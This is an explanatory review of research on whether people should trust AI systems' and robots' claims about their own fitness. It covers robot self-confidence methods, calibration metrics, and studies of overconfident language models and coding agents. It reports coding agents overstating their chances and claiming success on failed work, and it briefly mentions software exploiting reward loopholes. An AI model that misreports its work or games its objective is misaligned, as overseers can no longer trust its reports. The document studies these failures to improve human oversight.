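# How people decide whether to rely on an AI system's claims about its own fitness

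## What is being decided

Many AI systems and robots can now report on their own ability to do a job. A robot may display a confidence level before it sets off, and a coding assistant may report that it has finished. Someone then has to decide whether to let the machine go ahead or whether to accept its work, often with less information about the situation than the machine's sensors or logs record. Researchers in human factors, robotics, psychology and machine learning have each studied part of this decision, often under different names.

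Suppose a rescue team wants a ground robot to cross a damaged building. The *operator*, the person who decides whether the machine acts and can take over, sits at a remote command post and can let the robot drive itself or steer it by hand over a video link. Before the robot moves, she reads above her map that it has "good confidence" in reaching the goal. The wording comes from *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), in which online participants faced this kind of choice with a simulated robot. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) moved the scenario to a search for survivors after a disaster.

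Driving the robot by hand requires a high-bandwidth link and the operator's attention, while a robot left to drive itself may fall into a hole, and losing it can end the mission. The robot's sensors pick up nearby obstacles in detail, but the link may be too narrow to send all of that to the command post, so the operator has the robot's report in place of a full view. She can also switch between the two options, steering through the worst stretch herself and handing control back when the floor improves.

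*Fitness* is the ability to do a given task, under the conditions at hand, to the standard required. A robot that can cross clean concrete may be unfit to cross the same floor when it is covered in rubble, and a robot that needs an hour is unfit for a rescue that must be finished in twenty minutes. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean how well the parts of an autonomous robot suit its supervisors' expectations. A *self-report* is any statement or signal from a system about how fit it is for a task or how well it has done it. *Stated confidence* is a self-report given as a degree, such as "good" on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

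It is easy to overlook the required standard behind a robot's rating of itself. In the 2022 scheme, "good" means that the robot should exceed the user's expectations, and "fair" means that it is equally likely to exceed them or fall short. The expectation is a threshold that a user would normally choose, and an operator needs to know where it lies to understand the robot's claim.

*Trust* is a person's attitude that the system will do what is needed when something is at risk. *Reliance* is the act of letting the system do the task or following what it says. An operator who feels sure of a robot trusts it, and she relies on it when she presses the button for automatic control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places trust and reliance at different points on a chain from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, where other factors can affect whether one leads to the next.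 For example, an operator may trust the robot but still drive by hand because she has no time to engage the automatic mode.

People also rely on AI systems without trusting them much. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers adopt AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy, and criticises studies that treat accepted suggestions as a measure of trust. Information can change people's trust in a system without changing how much they rely on it. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, facts about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). Evidence that people trust a robot more after its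 self-report is therefore not enough to show that they make better decisions.

Decisions can go wrong in two ways. *Over-reliance* is relying on a system where it fails, as when the operator lets the robot cross and it falls through the floor. *Under-reliance* is not relying on it where it would have succeeded, as when she spends forty minutes steering the robot through a building it could have crossed alone. Under-reliance is much harder to notice than a wrecked robot, because there is no record of a crossing the robot was never allowed to attempt. Neither term implies that the operator reasoned badly. Relying on a robot that succeeds nine times in ten may be sensible, but it will still fail one time in ten. *Automation bias* is a fault in the reasoning itself, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. An operator shows it when she disregards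 a camera image of a sagging ceiling because the display reads "good".

### Kinds of self-report

Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, sort robot self-assessments by whether they come before, during or after a task. In their example, a rescuer at a partly collapsed building asks whether a robot can get in, and the robot answers that it has found an open path. This is a forecast made before the task. Once inside, the robot reaches a door that will not open. Asked whether it can break the door down, it replies that it does not think so, which updates the forecast with what it has found inside. Its later report, that the room is empty and that it got in through an opening in the wall, describes what has already happened.

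Conlon and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that falling debris or an unexpected obstacle can quickly make a forecast from the start of a task out of date. A report during the task can arrive too late for the operator to take over. Someone could in principle check a report made afterwards, but its purpose is usually to make checking unnecessary, so if the robot wrongly reports that a room is empty, people may never go back to look. *Overclaiming*, which means reporting more ability, work or success than the facts support, can occur before, during or after the task.

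Self-reports also differ in scope. A start-up check that ends in "all systems normal" concerns the robot's general readiness, whereas "good confidence in navigating to the goal" concerns its current task. A robot in perfect order may still fail because it faces a gap wider than its wheelbase, and a robot with one dead camera may cross an open hall without difficulty. Conlon and colleagues note that methods that monitor a robot's "vitals" can show that something has degraded without showing whether the damage will affect the outcome.

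The claim may be a number, a word, a warning light, a refusal or a plain "done". Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce both words and numbers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives "I'm not sure" and "I'm 70% sure" as examples. A word doesn't show how wide a range of scores it covers. "Good" ran from 0.25 to 0.75 on the 2022 robot's scale of −1 to +1, and from 0.6 to 0.75 on the 2024 scale of 0 to 1. A score four fifths of the way up would therefore read "good" on the first display and "very good" on the second. Neither score is a probability of success, since both depend on how far simulated runs land above or below the threshold.

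A warning light usually shows only on or off, and a refusal or a "done" doesn't indicate degree. The form of a claim therefore limits what people can learn from the record. They can score a number against outcomes directly, but to score a word they must first collect the outcomes that followed it. When an operator respects a refusal, there is no outcome to score, so people may never discover that a robot refuses too often.

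### Calibration and discrimination

The *base rate* is the share of such tasks the system completes, regardless of what it reports about itself. If robots of this model have crossed 70 of 100 comparable buildings, the base rate is 70%. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of successes. If a robot is well calibrated, 80% of the crossings for which it states 80% confidence succeed. Calibration is measured over many reports, so one failure after a report of 80% does not show that a robot is poorly calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well self-reports separate tasks the system can do from tasks it cannot. A robot discriminates well if it states higher confidence before the crossings it completes than before those it fails.

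Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group reports by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of successes, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score of zero is perfect. For discrimination, they often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen success carried higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AUROC depends only on how the confidence values are ranked, not on the values themselves.

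The two properties can come apart completely. In the table, three imaginary robots each attempt 100 crossings and complete 70.

| Robot | Stated confidence and outcomes | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every time; 70 of 100 succeed | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 100% before the 70 successes; 99% before the 30 failures | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 90% before 60 crossings, of which 54 succeed; 40% before 40 crossings, of which 16 succeed | 0 | 0.79 |

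Robot A's reports are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a good building from a bad one. Robot B is based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its reports separate success from failure perfectly, but it is far too confident whenever it fails.

Suppose the operator sends the robot only when she believes it has at least an 80% chance of crossing. With Robot A, she drives all 100 crossings by hand, including the 70 it would have completed, just as she would if she knew only the base rate. If she believes Robot B's estimates, she sends it every time and loses it 30 times. If she knows from its record that 99% means failure, she never loses it. With Robot C, she sends the robot on 60 crossings, and it fails on six. She drives the other 40 herself, including 16 it would have completed.

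A record of past outcomes can help people correct for poor calibration by converting the stated figure into an accurate one. No such correction helps with Robot A, because its reports are identical for every building. A newcomer who did not know the base rate could learn it from Robot A, but she could not learn whether to send the robot into a particular building. Servajean and Servajean therefore overstate slightly when they write that zero discrimination makes a confidence score entirely uninformative.

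A higher AUROC may reflect skill at the task rather than skill at self-assessment, because a system that is better at a task generally has more information with which to judge its own answers. Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure from psychology, meta-d′, which puts the quality of confidence ratings on the same scale as skill at the task. Dividing meta-d′ by task skill shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect, and a ratio of 1 means all of it. They apply the method to tasks with two possible answers, so it is less suited to a robot's mission than to a quiz.

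### Misuse, disuse and matching trust to capability

Concern about these decisions is older than language models. When computer-based decision aids spread in the 1980s, early studies found that users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms that the field still uses. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, and *disuse* is neglect of it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

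Their account of disuse applies directly to self-reports. They argued that false alarms are a common cause, and that these often arise because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. If a warning light comes on before many crossings that the robot then completes, operators will soon ignore it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) examined the manual alternative. People may not recognise that they have both options, or they may misjudge what each is worth. A robot's report of "good confidence" contains no information about how well the operator would drive it herself.

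Lee and See argue that a person's trust in automation should match its capability. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They call this match calibration, but the table uses the word for the match between a machine's stated confidence and its successes. Trust should also be specific to function and moment. For example, an operator might trust the robot's steering but doubt its ability to recognise people, and she might trust it less when smoke fills the corridor.

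An operator can get this match wrong even when the robot is perfectly calibrated, for instance by discounting everything it reports. She can also have good reasons for believing a robot that overstates its abilities. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which corresponds to what the trusted party can do. In their example, a person receives performance reports that greatly overstate the truth, so the person's trust is justified but not well-grounded.

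### How a machine's report differs from a colleague's

When a human colleague says he can get through the building, the operator has more to go on than his words. She may have watched him climb over rubble and inferred that he can probably also tell when a staircase is unsafe. Such inferences work tolerably well because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations, but machine abilities may not. A robot that plans a faultless route may fail to detect a glass door, and crossing one building is weak evidence that it can cross the next if conditions differ in a way that affects its sensors but would not matter to a person.

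The same holds for the quality of the self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that calibration and discrimination in language models vary across tasks, domains and models, so reliable reports on one job are only weak evidence that reports on another will be reliable. People also judge how sure a colleague is by how long he takes to answer, but Steyvers and Peters doubt that such cues will work the same way between people and language models. Superficial features such as the length of an answer can sway people instead, and Steyvers and Peters suspect that non-experts are especially susceptible.

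Lee and See also point out that two colleagues each know the other is forming an opinion of them, and that a person may behave reliably to earn a favour in return. Automation does neither, though it embodies its designers' intentions. In an experiment they describe, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could delegate a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Both were the same controller, so performance was constant. Trust predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed human. How participants thought others saw them mattered only with the supposed human. This may be because people consider the final responsibility theirs alone when their partner is a machine.

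Trust in automation can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts from observed performance and ends in something like faith. Lee and See cite work by Muir and Moray in which faith in the automation mattered early and predictability later, and in which a written description of the automation's purpose was enough to produce high initial trust. An operator may therefore believe a machine's account of itself before seeing it work. However, *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, a paper on decision support systems as teammates, suggests that people may trust these systems less than human teammates, partly because they assign blame differently and partly because of differences in "swift trust", the trust new teammates extend to one another before they have a shared history.

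People are not necessarily better judges of their own fitness than language models are. Steyvers and Peters report that, on the same tasks, both tend to be overconfident and can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They may form their confidence differently, however. Psychologists typically hold that human confidence comes from a second, separate assessment of the evidence that led to the answer, and a language model may make no such assessment unless prompted.

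## How a machine arrives at a claim about its own fitness

Some robots do make a separate assessment of their chances, because engineers have written software for it alongside the software that plans and drives. The "good confidence" on the rescue operator's display comes from a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe in full. Hutchins and colleagues had proposed machine self-confidence earlier, but in their version designers set the values by hand for each system. The newer method computes them from the robot's own planning, and it divides the assessment into five factors:

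- Alignment with user intent: did the robot turn the user's instruction into the right task?
- Model and data validity: does its model of the world match what its sensors record?
- Solver quality: is its planning method good enough for this task?
- Expected outcome assessment: are the likely results acceptable to the user?
- Historical performance and experience: how have this robot and others done on similar tasks?

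### Scoring simulated attempts

The operator in the rescue scenario reads the result of the outcome assessment. This assessment requires a model in which the robot can simulate itself doing the task, a plan, a measure of how well a run went, and the minimum the user will accept on that measure.

Suppose the standard is a crossing in at most twenty minutes. Before the robot sets off, its computer simulates the crossing many times, and each time it draws the uncertain parts, such as wheel slip, at random. It notes how many minutes each run has to spare or how many it runs over. It then averages the time to spare over all the runs, counting a late run as zero, and averages the overrun in the same way, counting a punctual run as zero. If G is the average gain and L the average shortfall, the basic form of the score is

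score = (G − L) / (G + L)

The score is +1 if every simulated run beats the standard, −1 if every run misses it, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls are equal. The table applies the formula to three imaginary buildings, each crossed ten times in simulation.

| Building | Simulated crossings | On time | G (minutes) | L (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | six are 6 minutes early, two are 2 minutes early, two are 10 minutes late | 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
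| School | as for the warehouse, but the two late runs are 30 minutes late | 80% | 4 | 6 | −0.20 |
| Office | five are 10 minutes early, five are 2 minutes late | 50% | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last step turns the score into a word. On the 2022 rescue robot's scale, where "good" ran from 0.25 to 0.75, the operator would read "good" for the warehouse and the office and something lower for the school. Yet the robot is late in half of the office runs and only a fifth of the school runs. The office's rating also contradicts the scale's definitions, under which a robot equally likely to beat or miss the standard should be rated "fair". Israelsen and colleagues give a case with the same proportions, in which equally likely results of −5 and +25 produce a score of about two thirds.

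Israelsen and colleagues deliberately weight results by size, so that the score reflects how far the robot is likely to beat or miss the standard as well as how often. Whether that suits a rescue depends on the consequences of being late. If two extra minutes are harmless, the office is the safest of the three buildings, but if the survivors have exactly twenty minutes of air, it is the worst. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they recommend a variant that counts only how often runs beat or miss the standard. It would give the warehouse and the school 0.6 each and the office 0.

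Very different prospects can also get the same score. A moderately positive score may mean frequent small gains with a rare heavy loss, or frequent small losses with a rare large gain, and an operator deciding whether to risk an expensive robot would want to know which. The number of simulated runs matters too. Conlon and colleagues used ten runs per assessment in their 2024 experiments. A robot that fails one crossing in twenty would complete ten simulated runs without a failure about 60% of the time, and would then receive a perfect score.

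It can be hard to tell from a number what standard it sets. Israelsen and colleagues test their method on a simulated delivery truck that must reach an address before a motorcycle gang catches it. The truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step on the road. They set the standard at zero points, which means the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught. A truck that arrives safely after more than ten steps still counts as a failure.

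In 10,000 simulated runs on one road layout, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was below zero. The truck was following the best possible plan for that layout, so the score was low because the task was hard. On another, easier layout, the score fell to −1 because the planning software had not finished when the runs began. An operator who saw only the score could not tell whether it was low because of the road or the plan, although she might cancel the trip in the first case and allow more planning time in the second.

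The solver quality factor separates the two cases. It compares the simulated results of the robot's fast planner with those of a slower planner that designers trust, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means the two do equally well. The trusted planner is too slow to run on the robot, so a statistical model predicts what it would have achieved. In the truck example, the researchers trained that model on 341 random road networks. They also compared planners directly and found that looking about nine moves ahead was enough on a map with 13 junctions but far too little on one with 45. A planner's record on small maps would therefore have been a poor guide to its performance on a larger one.

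The other three factors are much less developed. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues wrote that only the outcome and solver assessments had been fully implemented and validated, and they added a first version of the model check. Israelsen and colleagues suggest testing the model against logs of real runs, but no such logs exist before a robot's first job in a new place. They also know of no technique for establishing whether the robot's version of a task includes everything the user cares about. A "good" on the display is therefore based on the assumption that the robot has the right map and instructions.

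### Checks during the task

The simulated runs use the map that the robot had at the start, so the forecast goes out of date if debris falls later, but the display still reads "good". The forecast can also become too pessimistic, such as when someone clears the rubble.

The simulations are too slow to repeat every second to keep the claim up to date. In the 2024 experiments, one assessment took 46 seconds on average, because the computer had to run a detailed simulator several times. Conlon and colleagues therefore add a check that takes about three thousandths of a second and determines when a new assessment is worth running. They call this method Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment.

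While the first simulations run, the computer stores the position they predict for the robot at each moment of the task. Once the robot is moving, the computer compares its measured position with the stored prediction every second, using a measure called the surprise index. The index is the total probability of all the outcomes that were less likely, according to the model, than the one that occurred. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the index is 1 when the robot is exactly where the model predicted, about 0.05 when it is two standard deviations away, and about 0.003 when it is three standard deviations away. When the index falls below a threshold set by the designer, the computer simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position and sends the operator a new confidence level.

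In one simulated test, the robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, using a map that left out a patch of rough ground and a wall. Its reported confidence started high, dropped at about 20 seconds when it met the rough ground, and fell almost to zero at about 40 seconds when it found the wall. Conlon and colleagues tried seven thresholds for triggering a reassessment. Higher thresholds led to more reassessments, which kept the reported confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have produced but took up more of the robot's time. The test did not count assessment time toward the 60 seconds, but an operator with a real deadline would have to, and a single reassessment would use up most of that minute.

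In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tested whether a robot performs better when it reassesses its confidence during a task. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters, and it chose the destination it was most confident of reaching. Reassessment did not change the number of deliveries when the craters stayed where the map showed them. When the researchers moved the craters after the start, the robot that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than the one that kept its first estimate. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared and fell when they appeared, so the method can correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance. However, the simulated robot moved exactly as its model predicted, and the only outdated information was the positions of the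 obstacles.

The check covers only the quantities its designer chose to monitor. If it follows position alone, it misses an overheating motor until the robot slows down. A vague model can also hide trouble, because no position looks unlikely if the model allows for the robot being almost anywhere. A new forecast is better than the old one only if the robot can add the cause of the discrepancy to its map. A robot that registered an unexpected halt but could not identify the obstacle might simulate the same clear corridor and report "good" a second time. In the tests with a real robot, Conlon and colleagues attached machine-readable tags to the obstacles so that recognition errors would not confuse the results.

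Assumption-alignment tracking checks whether the assumptions behind the robot's design hold, instead of examining its predictions. Every robot's software rests on assumptions, for instance that the vehicle fits along its route, that its position readings are accurate and that its processor will not overheat. Programmers write a check for each important assumption, and each check returns yes or no while the robot works. A failed check can show the operator which assumption no longer holds, which a confidence word does not. If the position readings have become unreliable, she may be able to guide the robot by video until they recover.

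Israelsen and colleagues, who propose an alternative method, doubt that checking assumptions can cover a complex robot. The number of assumptions can be enormous, and checking them could take more computing power than the software being monitored. Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. A failed assumption often only changes the chance of success. For example, the truck may still arrive after a fault if the gang's motorcycles break down. Software can also go wrong when every assumption holds, by finding a loophole that earns points in a way its designers never intended.

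Most of these objections concern how complete the checks can be, and a partial list could still help an operator. A more serious problem for her is that a list of failed checks, like a reading of the robot's "vitals", isn't a forecast. Conlon and colleagues raise this objection to a 2022 system by Gautam and colleagues, which monitors departures from design assumptions.

### Language models

When a language model is asked how sure it is, it produces a number such as "90" the same way it produces any other word, by calculating which piece of text is likely to come next given the conversation so far, including its own earlier answer. It normally doesn't run simulations or compare anything with a standard. Training may have made the number informative, but the model didn't calculate it from 90 successes in 100 attempts.

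An engineer who doubts the rescue robot's "good" can look up the standard, read the simulated runs and repeat the calculation with a different map. A language model's "90%" comes with none of these, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out what produced it.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion adjustable values. A model first answered a factual question, then, in a separate step, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. They measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones just before it wrote the number. They then took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The main analysis used only the cases where this replacement sharply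 reduced the model's preference for high ratings.

Researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the replacement and traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. One of the two models has more than 500,000 possible connections between components, and the other has almost 700,000. Keeping only about 3,000 of them preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated between 74% and 79% of it. Mostly the same components appeared for all three sets of questions, so they seem to be a general feature of the model rather than specific to one subject.

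The researchers also tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers replaced "architect" with the correct answer, a paraphrase of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an implausible one ("board game"). Across many such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high ratings by similar amounts. The correct answer lowered it by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale, and a plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.7. The components apparently raise confidence when the answer is the one the model itself gave, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

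The substitution test does not establish that a language model's stated confidence is unrelated to correctness. Zhao and colleagues ran it on one model and one set of questions, and they set aside the cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence. When they traced those cases separately, they found a different set of leading components, with no overlap. Stated confidence may therefore combine a part unrelated to correctness with a part that reflects it. That would fit Steyvers and Peters's finding that language models can be about as good as people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues regard the components as only part of the system that produces confidence, and they cite a competing account by Kumaran and colleagues, in which the model retrieves a stored confidence value.

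The researchers also weakened the components' influence while the models rated their answers. In Llama, on one set of questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02, which is strong evidence that the components help to cause the overconfidence. A slightly gentler intervention gave more useful ratings, although its calibration error was higher, at 0.063. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.146, compared with 0.161 for the stronger intervention, and lower scores are better. If the Brier score worsens while calibration improves, the ratings have probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stronger intervention thus made the model more like Robot A in the earlier example, whose 70% was accurate on average but didn't help in choosing a building.

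These results come from very small models by current standards, although a partial repeat on a model with seven billion adjustable values found the same pattern. They also concern ratings of short factual answers that a model has already given. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the same components would shape a different kind of claim, such as a coding assistant's promise to finish a long job.

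### When the model of the world is wrong

Suppose the floor of the damaged building has a hole that is missing from the robot's map. The robot drives over solid floor in every simulated crossing, so the outcome assessment is +1. Ten thousand more simulations would return the same score, because extra runs reduce random sampling error but don't correct the map. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because most of the data behind the score come from the robot's own version of the task. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overrate themselves because they don't know enough to recognize their mistakes.

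The method offers two partial protections. The user sets the standard, so the robot cannot raise its score by lowering its goals. A poor result on one factor can also cast doubt on another, so a low rating for the model of the world would be a reason to distrust a high outcome score. But the missing hole is an error in the model, and the robot has no observations to test the model against before its first crossing.

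Event-triggered reassessment brings in evidence from outside the model, which makes it the best defence described here, but that evidence arrives only after the operator has sent the robot in. If the sensors do not pick up the hole, the robot's position will match the prediction until it reaches the edge. Assumption-alignment tracking would help if a programmer had written a check for solid floor, but people write those checks from their own understanding of the task, so an assumption nobody noticed goes unchecked.

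In a language model, the answer and the confidence rating both depend on what the model learned in training. If its training texts repeated a false claim often enough, even a rating that drew on everything the model had learned would be high. The components that Zhao and colleagues found add a second problem, because a rating may leave out uncertainty that the model represents internally. They cite work by Orgad and colleagues showing that language models encode more information about the truth of their answers than they express. Better access to that information could correct the second problem, but it would not reveal a falsehood that the model had learned as fact.

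Israelsen and colleagues conclude that a self-assessment needs validation against measured performance, by comparing the outcomes a machine predicted with those that followed.

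## How often such claims are right

For language models, researchers have mostly compared predictions with outcomes on programming tasks, because automatic tests can determine whether an attempt succeeded. The models usually work as *agents*, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps with little human help. Newer models have replaced most of those studied, so the exact figures describe systems that few people would now choose. Nearly all the errors are in the same direction, however, and researchers have also found false claims of success in the newest models they have tested.

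### Before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in a single attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt the task.

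Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell and the ability to distinguish successes from failures improved as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some newer models do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. The results may therefore understate what those models can do in ordinary use.

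Barkan and colleagues also tested how models act on forecasts of their own success by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of any contract it accepted before it saw the next offer. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences and arranged the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

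The models were instructed to treat any contract they had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its choices and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the end than at the start.

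These models had hardly improved at telling good contracts from bad ones. Accepting fewer contracts cannot earn money by itself, because randomly chosen contracts break even however many a model accepts. The models profited by using an ability they already had. Earlier, their forecasts had been so high that they accepted nearly every contract, so they could not use it. Robot B in the earlier example had the same problem.

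Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their forecasts. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a certain level and declined them below it, even where that confidence was a poor predictor of success. The level was above 50%, as it would be for a person who dislikes losing a dollar more than she likes winning one. The choices were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, but the models earned less than they could have because the forecasts were too high.

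The contracts were probably easier to judge than real work. The researchers drew them from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, which left out the borderline cases.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on harder tasks. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software in which the average solution edits about four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the agent that did the work, estimated that agent's chance of success. It could read the files but not run any code. The table shows the average estimate at each stage and the share of tasks the model solved. Some estimates are calculated from the published gap between prediction and outcome, so they may be off by a point.

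| Model | Solved | Estimate before | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished harder tasks from easier ones. Agreement between models did not make predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

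### During the task

Barkan and colleagues expected AI agents to estimate their chances of success more accurately as they worked, because they would have more information about the task. The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Claude models about 500 repairs to real software. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and had to estimate its chance of success after every one.

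The expectation was wrong for most of the models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at telling the tasks they would complete from the tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete and later rose slowly on the tasks they would fail. An operator would have learned more from their early reports than from their late ones. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two apart as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better than the others at predicting their results.

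Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and on 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. The agents often failed, but their confidence fell nearly as much on the tasks they solved. Claude's fell more on those, by 46 points on average, compared with 38 points on tasks it failed. Someone who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have cut off successful attempts as well as failing ones. The simulated robot in the previous section lost confidence when it met a wall that was missing from its map, but these agents' loss of confidence did not track any such obstacle.

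Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the second and stayed there, but with only 22 successes, the gain could be due to chance. Confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, for reasons that are unclear. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second agent and asked it to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

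### Judging a finished solution

Once a solution exists, a model can inspect it before estimating whether it works. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the second agent read the finished change and could explore the altered software, but it could not run the tests. Its average estimates of success were 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual rate of 35%, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%.

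Inspection did not clearly improve discrimination and may have harmed it. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51, respectively. The intervals are too wide to show that any single model got worse. They also include both chance and a moderately useful signal, so the study is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than of poor discrimination.

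Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution makes a model give less weight to the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, and the finished code failed. An agent that judged the task beforehand, from the request and the existing code, estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was an exact internal name that it could not confirm without an outside reference. The agent that saw the finished code estimated an 82% chance and described the logic as sound.

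In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own solutions and each other's, so favouritism towards their own work cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

The researchers then told the reviewing agent to find problems with the solution before giving an estimate. Another fix that failed was a one-line addition to a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer thought it was sensible and gave it 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new information and gave it 25%.

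The bug-finding prompt lowered every model's average estimate across the 100 tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Reviewers still gave 45% of the failed solutions an estimate of at least 70%, compared with 72% of the failed solutions under the ordinary prompt. Each review cost 52 cents instead of 23.

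An agent that lowers all its estimates will look better calibrated whenever most attempts fail, even if it is no better at telling good attempts from bad. This apparently happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones, while its AUROC did not improve. Applying a standard statistical correction to its ordinary estimates gave far better calibration, with an error of 0.01. But the ordinary estimates barely separated good solutions from bad, so the corrected ones would mostly be close to the base rate, much like Robot A's constant 70%.

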